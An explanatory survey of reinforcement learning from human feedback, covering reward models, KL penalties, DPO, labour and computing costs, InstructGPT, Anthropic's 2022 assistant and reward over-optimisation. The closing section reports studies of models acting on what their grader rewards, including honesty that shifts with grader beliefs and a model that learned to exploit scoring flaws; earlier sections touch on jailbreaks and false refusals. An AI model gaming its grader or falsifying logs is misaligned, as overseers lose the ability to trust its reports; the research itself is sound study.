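# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language-model alignment: how it works, what it costs, and how well it resists attack

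## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards behaviour people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those picks by scoring answers, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Since 2022 developers have used the method to train language models to be helpful in conversation and to refuse requests for harmful material. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way. It is now part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between the imitation of example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

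### What text prediction leaves out

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters so that it gives each actual next token a high probability. This training does not specifically reward useful answers. Lambert gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B without post-training, the further training that follows this stage. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

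Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Training on better text reduces this mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that imitation training penalizes a made-up fact no more than a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it rewards a model for reproducing bad human writing as well as good.

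One could instead write a rule for good answers and train the model on that. For summaries, one such rule is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a machine's summary shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues checked ROUGE against the people they had hired to judge summaries and found that it matched their judgments less often when the summaries were better. The two agreed about 57% of the time on pairs from a model trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from a better model trained on human feedback.

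Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, observe that qualities like tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer for a model to copy, and that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Comparisons are also noisy. In the summarisation work of 2020, the hired judges (labellers) agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

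### From simulated robots to summaries

The method was developed outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent continued training. On the robot tasks, 700 choices were enough to come close to training on the true reward. Atari was harder, with good results on some games and weak ones on others. A more telling result was that a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which nobody had a formula, after 900 choices that took less than an hour to make.

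OpenAI then applied the method to text. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to shift the style of GPT-2, an early language model, and people preferred the result to the original 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. In response, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, worked much more closely with their labellers, and gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Some of the advantage came from length, because labellers liked longer summaries. OpenAI's *Learning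 to summarize with human feedback* reports that the preference for the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model was 70% before correcting for length and 65% after.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the help of about forty contractors, extending the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. This work established the three-step sequence that most later projects adopted.

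The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. The objective is the same as in the original training, but the text is now all questions and answers, so the model learns the form of a helpful reply. However, none of these examples shows the model what to avoid. RLHF adds that information through comparisons. As Lambert explains, it works on whole answers and marks some as better and others as worse.

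This step produces the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy is the language model, and each action is choosing the next word.

### Fitting the reward model

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and labellers mark which they prefer. Each judgement between two answers is one comparison. The developers then take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give a higher number to the answer the labellers preferred. This is the reward model, which some papers call a preference model.

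The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the Greek letter sigma, turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives something close to 0 or 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. To fit the scores, training minimises this loss over all the comparisons:

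loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that people prefer A. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 with natural logarithms. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the larger error gets the larger correction. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores move towards values whose implied percentages match people's actual choices.

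Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and developers set a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their labellers had written scored zero on average.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models by swapping people's roles in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person. The larger model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Each doubling of the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%.

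### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last step, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. No person takes part in this loop, so training can use far more answers than people have compared. OpenAI used a million generated summaries in this step, with a reward model trained on about 65,000 human comparisons.

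The score is only an estimate of what people like, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up with answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt and y the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the new policy writes that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy. The developers choose β, which sets the strength of the deduction. The average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

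In the earlier example, answer A has a score of 1.2. Suppose β is 0.1. If the new policy is as likely to write A as the old one was, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and nothing is deducted from the reward. If the new policy is four times as likely to write A, the deduction is 0.1 × 1.39, or 0.14, and the total reward falls to 1.06. At about 22,000 times as likely, the logarithm is 10, the deduction is 1.0, and A's total reward is 0.2, the same as answer B's at its old probability. Training then stops pushing the policy further towards A. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so making each of a hundred tokens 10.5% likelier is enough to reach this factor. With β at 1, the two rewards are equal when A is only 2.7 times as likely as before.

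According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained several policies against one reward model with different values of β and had labellers judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less even as the predicted score kept rising, and at the extreme, higher scores went with worse summaries. Raising the reward model's score past the point where people still find the answers better is called over-optimisation. In an example published by OpenAI, a 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and the over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing.

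### Direct preference optimisation

Running a policy, a reward model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm together is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without two of the three. The reward with its KL penalty has an exact best policy: multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this equation gives the reward in terms of the policy. An answer's reward equals β × log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and the pairwise loss becomes

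loss = −log σ(β × log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

The language model now also serves as the reward model. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, and at least as well at summarisation and short dialogues.

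The method saves computing and engineering, but people still have to supply the comparisons, so the cost of labour is unchanged. It is also unsettled which approach trains the better model. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or when the assumed link between scores and choices is wrong. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still does better than the simpler alternatives, but acknowledges that the benefit is hard to quantify.

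### What there is to pay

Training a model on human preferences first requires labour. People spend hours writing and comparing answers, and researchers spend hours instructing and checking those people. The 2020 summaries took thousands of labeller hours. A developer can replace some of this labour with AI feedback, meaning comparisons or scores from a model instead of a person.

Collecting comparisons takes calendar time as well as money, because a team cannot buy them all in advance. The most useful ones are on-policy data, which compare answers written by the current model or a close relative, so the team cannot collect them until that model exists. According to Lambert, data that a team cannot feed straight into its training often goes stale and wastes resources.

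Most of the computing goes into reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way. Besides the policy, this stage needed the starting policy to calculate the penalty for drifting from it, the reward model, and another network, the same size as the policy, to predict rewards.

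The finished model has two more drawbacks. The first is the alignment tax, the ability a model loses on other tasks because of alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues found lower scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and reduced the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the last training step. The second is false refusal, which burdens users after training rather than the developer during it. A model falsely refuses when it declines a harmless request, such as explaining how to kill a process on a computer.

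### Attacks, and two reasons to retrain

A model may refuse a harmful request worded the way its trainers expected but comply when someone rewords it. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In red teaming, people or other models deliberately search for prompts that cause bad behaviour so that developers can fix it. Some developers also use a safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or answers and can block them.

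The usual measure of resistance to attack is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful answer under a stated test. If 12 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 6%. The rate depends heavily on the test. If an attacker can try ten times for each request, and each try independently has a 6% chance of success, the attacker succeeds on 46% of requests against the same model. Rates also vary with the choice of requests and with who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, so figures from different tests are seldom comparable.

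Developers have a reason to retrain even when nobody is attacking the model. The reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from the ones people originally compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this on the video game Pong. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on without end. Developers can address this by collecting new comparisons between the current policy's answers, but how much this helps depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model during training. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed set of comparisons 71% of the time. For simple changes of style, the new comparisons made no difference.

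The other reason for retraining is that attackers find prompts that training did not cover. This can happen even if the model has not changed since its release and its reward model scores ordinary answers well, because the prompts are new. Fresh comparisons on everyday prompts do little to fix this. The developer needs examples of the attack, together with the answers the model should have given, and has to check that the fix has not made the model refuse harmless requests. Retraining therefore counts as a cost of resisting attack only when attacks were the reason for it. Much of what developers spent on repeated rounds of training in 2022 and 2023 went on keeping the reward model current.

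## InstructGPT, 2022: forty contractors and under two per cent of the computing

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, further trained with RLHF. OpenAI trained it in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In January 2022 it became the default on OpenAI's API, through which outside developers pay to use its models. Ouyang and colleagues published figures for the labour and computing involved, and concluded that alignment took few resources compared with the original training of GPT-3.

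### Forty people and 33,000 rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and needed a score of roughly six out of seven to pass. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each.

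The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts. Early in the project, they would write one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training prompts from it by picking different examples each time. The prompt count therefore overstates how much the contractors wrote, and their answers to the contractor-written prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

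The contractors also ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. They saw between four and nine answers at a time instead of two. Ranking K answers settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

- 4 answers: 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons
- 9 answers: 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons

The 33,000 prompts therefore gave between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. Ranking reduces the reading, since a labeller who ranks nine answers reads nine texts but would have to read 72 to judge the same 36 pairs separately.

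The 36 comparisons from one person's ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 independent comparisons, because they share the same answers and the same judge. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training answers that didn't carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt together, which also reduced the computation needed.

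To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Where it did measure agreement, the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second labeller would often have disagreed with the first, but the researchers couldn't see where from a single label. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the rate at which the training labellers agreed with each other.

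### Why the computing was cheap

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations per second for a day. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. Together that is about 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. The researchers also saved computing by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. Larger reward models were less stable in training.

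According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), so little training was enough because it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out with prompts. It could teach the model little that was new. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They also cared about the cost because developers may skip an alignment method that is expensive or makes their models worse.

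### What the two per cent leaves out

The under-2% figure covers only computing. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the labour at about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Across 40 people, that is about 500 hours each, or twelve and a half full-time weeks. The News International reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contractors earned from $15 an hour. One of them, Alexej Savreux, is among the labellers thanked in the InstructGPT paper. At $15 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost $300,000 in wages, though OpenAI may have paid a different rate for the original work.

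The computing figure leaves out the work of hiring and managing the labellers, writing the code and running the research. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from the winter of 2022–23, that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. He called the guess "pretty rough", but it is several times the computing figure. He also thought that aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar amount of effort, so the percentage is low partly because GPT-3 was expensive. Had GPT-3 cost a tenth as much to develop, the same work would have come to 50–200% of its cost. The work also caused delay, since the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

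The computing figures also cover only the final training runs. Ouyang and colleagues say that the total including experiments was still a fraction of GPT-3's cost, but they don't break it down. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives such a breakdown for Olmo 3, a recent family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took more than 91% of the computing at every post-training stage, compared with 68.5% in pretraining. Counting only final runs therefore understates the computing for post-training by a factor of at least eleven, and for pretraining by a factor of about three.

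Even the final runs can now require substantial computing. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training the ordinary instruction-following version took 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the 1.12 million used for the base model. The version that reasons at length before answering took 96,561 GPU-hours, or 8.6%. These figures are only loosely comparable with InstructGPT's, since Olmo 3's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, and most of the extra computing went into generating very long answers.

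Repeated rounds of feedback also added little to InstructGPT's cost, since most of the comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Later programmes were much larger. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for one family of models in 2023. According to nanoguy's *ChatGPT is powered by a hidden army of contractors*, OpenAI itself was by then using over a thousand contractors.

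### What the labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prefix with examples of instructions being followed. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size.

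Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have favoured the model, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Newly hired labellers who had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Still, none of the judges had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

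Labellers also checked for invented facts in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied. Averaged over the model sizes, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained invented facts, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. Truthfulness improved less uniformly than preference. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models beat GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

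Public datasets would have been a cheaper source of training examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language-processing tasks into instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even the model trained only on the contractors' roughly 13,000 examples did slightly better than both. This is probably because public datasets tend to contain tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

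The paid examples also seemed to help with tasks they barely covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French and answer questions about code. The researchers showed this only through selected examples, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. If the effect is general, it matters for cost, because nobody could afford to pay people to supervise a model on every task it might do.

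### The alignment tax, measured

RLHF on customers' prompts made the model worse at some tasks that customers seldom asked for. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
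| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next event) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For the last column, OpenAI mixed in eight passages of GPT-3's original training data for every answer the model wrote. This restored most of the lost scores and hardly changed labellers' preferences. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. On the smallest model, a penalty a hundred times the usual strength failed to restore the scores and greatly reduced the reward.

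Mixing in the original training text only partly repaired the losses, especially when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, RLHF alone scored 13.1, and RLHF with the original text scored 15.2. A model with only supervised fine-tuning scored just 15.8, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation for the decline. Mixing in the original text might also bring back undesirable behavior learned from it.

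### Helpfulness came first

During training, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". They deferred the harder question of when a model should refuse a request. Only about 7% of the ranking prompts contained sensitive content.

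RLHF made InstructGPT better at doing what it was told, including when it was told to be offensive. The researchers had InstructGPT and GPT-3 complete 5,000 sentence openings and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater that gives less toxic text a lower score. With an instruction to be respectful, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 0.233. With no instruction, they were almost equal, at 0.234 and 0.231. With an instruction to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 only 0.285. At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT's score under that instruction was about twice GPT-3's.

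In most cases the models followed instructions even where that could cause real harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the models' greatest limitation. OpenAI warned at the launch that the models might be easier to misuse, and said it would go on reviewing customers' applications, filtering unsafe output and monitoring for abuse. The 2% figure doesn't include any of that work. It is good evidence that OpenAI could make GPT-3 much more useful with little additional computing, but not that it could make the model resist misuse as easily, because the training didn't aim for that. In August 2022 OpenAI still said that InstructGPT did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

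Ouyang and colleagues proposed future work on adversarial data collection, in which labellers search for a model's worst behaviour and add labelled examples of it to the training data. They also warned that refusal training could lead to false refusals.

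## Anthropic's assistant, 2022: a reward model refreshed every week

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, published its first RLHF assistant in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had put off the question of when a model should refuse a request. Anthropic trained its assistant both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and late in the project it replaced the reward model and the policy about once a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes both efforts, including what went wrong.

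The main model had 52 billion parameters. The researchers put sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the model's input, recorded its predictions, and trained it to make the same predictions without the samples. OpenAI's contractors had written example answers for its model to imitate, but this method needed none. It produced a usable starting policy with very little labour, so most of the human work went into comparisons.

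### Who compared what

Workers chatted with the model and saw two possible answers at each turn. In helpfulness conversations they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In red-teaming conversations they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The conversation then continued from the answer they had picked, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The model behind the chat window improved as the project went on:

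| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several answers (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for some five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly stage brought in about 4,400 comparisons a week and supplied 14% of the total.

Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers there supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers screened these workers by reading their conversations, without checking their choices. They reasoned that people who write well and vary their questions also judge answers well, and kept working with those who passed.

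When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and OpenAI's researchers had agreed with their summary labellers 77% of the time. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did, probably because training on many people's choices averages out some of the noise. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most people make, such as the workers' frequent preference for answers containing broken web links, and more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce them.

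### How a reward model goes stale

Bai and colleagues first checked whether the gap between two of the reward model's scores accurately predicted how often people would choose one answer over the other. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, it did so on answers like those in the training comparisons. When the gap implied that people would choose one answer 73% of the time, workers chose it about that often.

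Reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from those answers. It makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy's ordinary output comes to resemble the few best answers that people compared, and eventually goes beyond them. The reward model was trained on little or no data in this range, so it has to extrapolate, and it scores some answers too highly. Because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, the policy learns to produce those overrated answers. The score keeps rising but becomes a worse and worse measure of what people would choose. The missing information can only come from people comparing the answers that the policy writes now.

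Length is a common example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a set of comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns that longer is always better, though at some point extra length stops helping. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports the same problem with a reward learned from example answers instead of comparisons. The examples averaged 532 tokens, but under a frozen reward the policy's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. Refitting the reward to the policy's recent answers suppressed the growth.

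Even with fresh comparisons, Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on answers from later models. The final version, trained on all the data, matched the workers' choice in 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, 70% from the second stage and 67% from the weekly models. Part of this decline comes from having few examples of very good answers, which more data can fix. But good answers are also harder to tell apart and tend to have similar scores, so the reward model would lose some accuracy even with more data.

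This diagnosis led Anthropic to adopt a weekly routine. The researchers trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, they gave the workers several versions of the model at once to preserve some variety. Meta adopted weekly batches the following year.

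None of the 22,000 weekly comparisons came from red teaming, so the updates gave the reward model no examples of new attacks. They trained it to distinguish good helpful answers from better ones. The cost of these five weeks should therefore be counted under ordinary RLHF rather than keeping up with attackers.

### Testing the weekly updates

Workers clearly preferred the weekly-updated model to one trained only on the earlier data, but the updated model also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness alone, with identical settings and equal amounts of data. Workers clearly preferred the policy that used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages to the one that used the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model.

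This rules out the extra data and the settings as explanations. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because only a third of the second policy's data came from them and another third came from the best-of-16 stage. Bai and colleagues point out that the workers had probably also become better at the job by then. The test is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number between worse ones, but it doesn't show whether the updates had to be weekly.

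### Over-optimisation

To see when a policy begins to exploit its reward model, Bai and colleagues split the 140,000 comparisons from the first two stages into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained a policy against one and used the other only to evaluate the policy's answers. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other.

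Both reward models had learned from the same workers answering the same kinds of question, so a real improvement should have raised both scores. The extra gain on one came from over-optimisation, in which the policy learned to satisfy quirks in that model's half of the data. The experiment probably understates the problem, because an error common to both halves, such as a preference for broken links, raises both scores without opening a gap between them. Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation than smaller ones.

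The experiment needed no new human labels, which is its attraction, but it can't show whether people actually come to like the answers less. Measuring that directly takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They could then train a policy against a small model and look up the "true" score at any moment. It rose, peaked and fell, and this formula fitted the curve:

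R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the true score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger reward model has a smaller β, so the curve peaks later and higher.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. At a distance of 10 the gain is 3.1, close to its maximum. At 20 it has dropped to 2.0, and at 28 it is about zero, so people would like the answers no better than before training, though the small reward model would still score them higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

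In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty stopped the policy sooner, but the true score at any given distance from the starting model was the same as without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

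### What another round of comparisons buys

The formula can also be used to estimate how much retraining improves the true score. If new comparisons restart the curve, a policy can cover a distance of 20 in two rounds of 10, gaining 3.1 in each for a total of 6.2, compared with 2.0 in a single run. In general, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds β × d × log k to the true score. Each extra round adds less than the one before, so going from one round to two adds about three times as much as going from four to five. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up from round to round, but they did not test it.

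Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later ran four rounds with a simulated labeller (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025). Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. The best results came from two practices Anthropic had also used, pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Restarting helped because a policy that had already over-optimised was hard to correct. The models were very small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 to 160 million in the reward models, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger ones.

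Collecting a larger batch of comparisons at the outset is a poor substitute for new rounds. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that when a developer picks the pairs without knowing which answers are good, the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 100,000 comparisons to a million increases it by only about 10%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated labeller, fitted this rule closely.

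Comparing the current policy's answers avoids that assumption, because the policy has already learned something about which answers are good. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their policy matched one trained in one go on 200,000. The labeller was again a model. The method also picked the pairs of answers about which the reward model was least certain, so the frequent updates account for only part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons.

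Asghari and colleagues note that retraining from scratch, as Anthropic did, works better at shorter intervals but soon takes too much computing, so they adjusted the existing models instead. Updating an existing model can be unstable. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a reward model that received continuous, unbalanced updates fell to near-chance accuracy and produced a worse policy than a frozen reward model did.

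### Models that act on what the grader rewards

In all these experiments, a policy over-optimises simply by drifting into answers that its reward model scores incorrectly. Gao and colleagues distinguished this from actively manipulating the reward model, which they thought their models were too weak to do. More capable models can at least represent the grader (whatever scores their answers) and act on what they have learned about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) called this reward-seeking and devised a way to measure it.

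The researchers fine-tuned each model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that presented claims about what its grader wants as fact. Simply stating such a claim to a model doesn't work well, since the model may not treat it as true. They made two copies of each model. One was trained on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses list comprehensions than the second. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Because the two parties always want opposite things, a model that favours both parties' preferences equally, or was just trained on a lot of text about list comprehensions, won't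 produce a large gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which had no safety training. The grader gap grew over the run, but the gaps stayed small when neither party was the grader. The same pattern appeared in honesty tests, where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a log. Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on whether the invented documents had said that graders reward honesty. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

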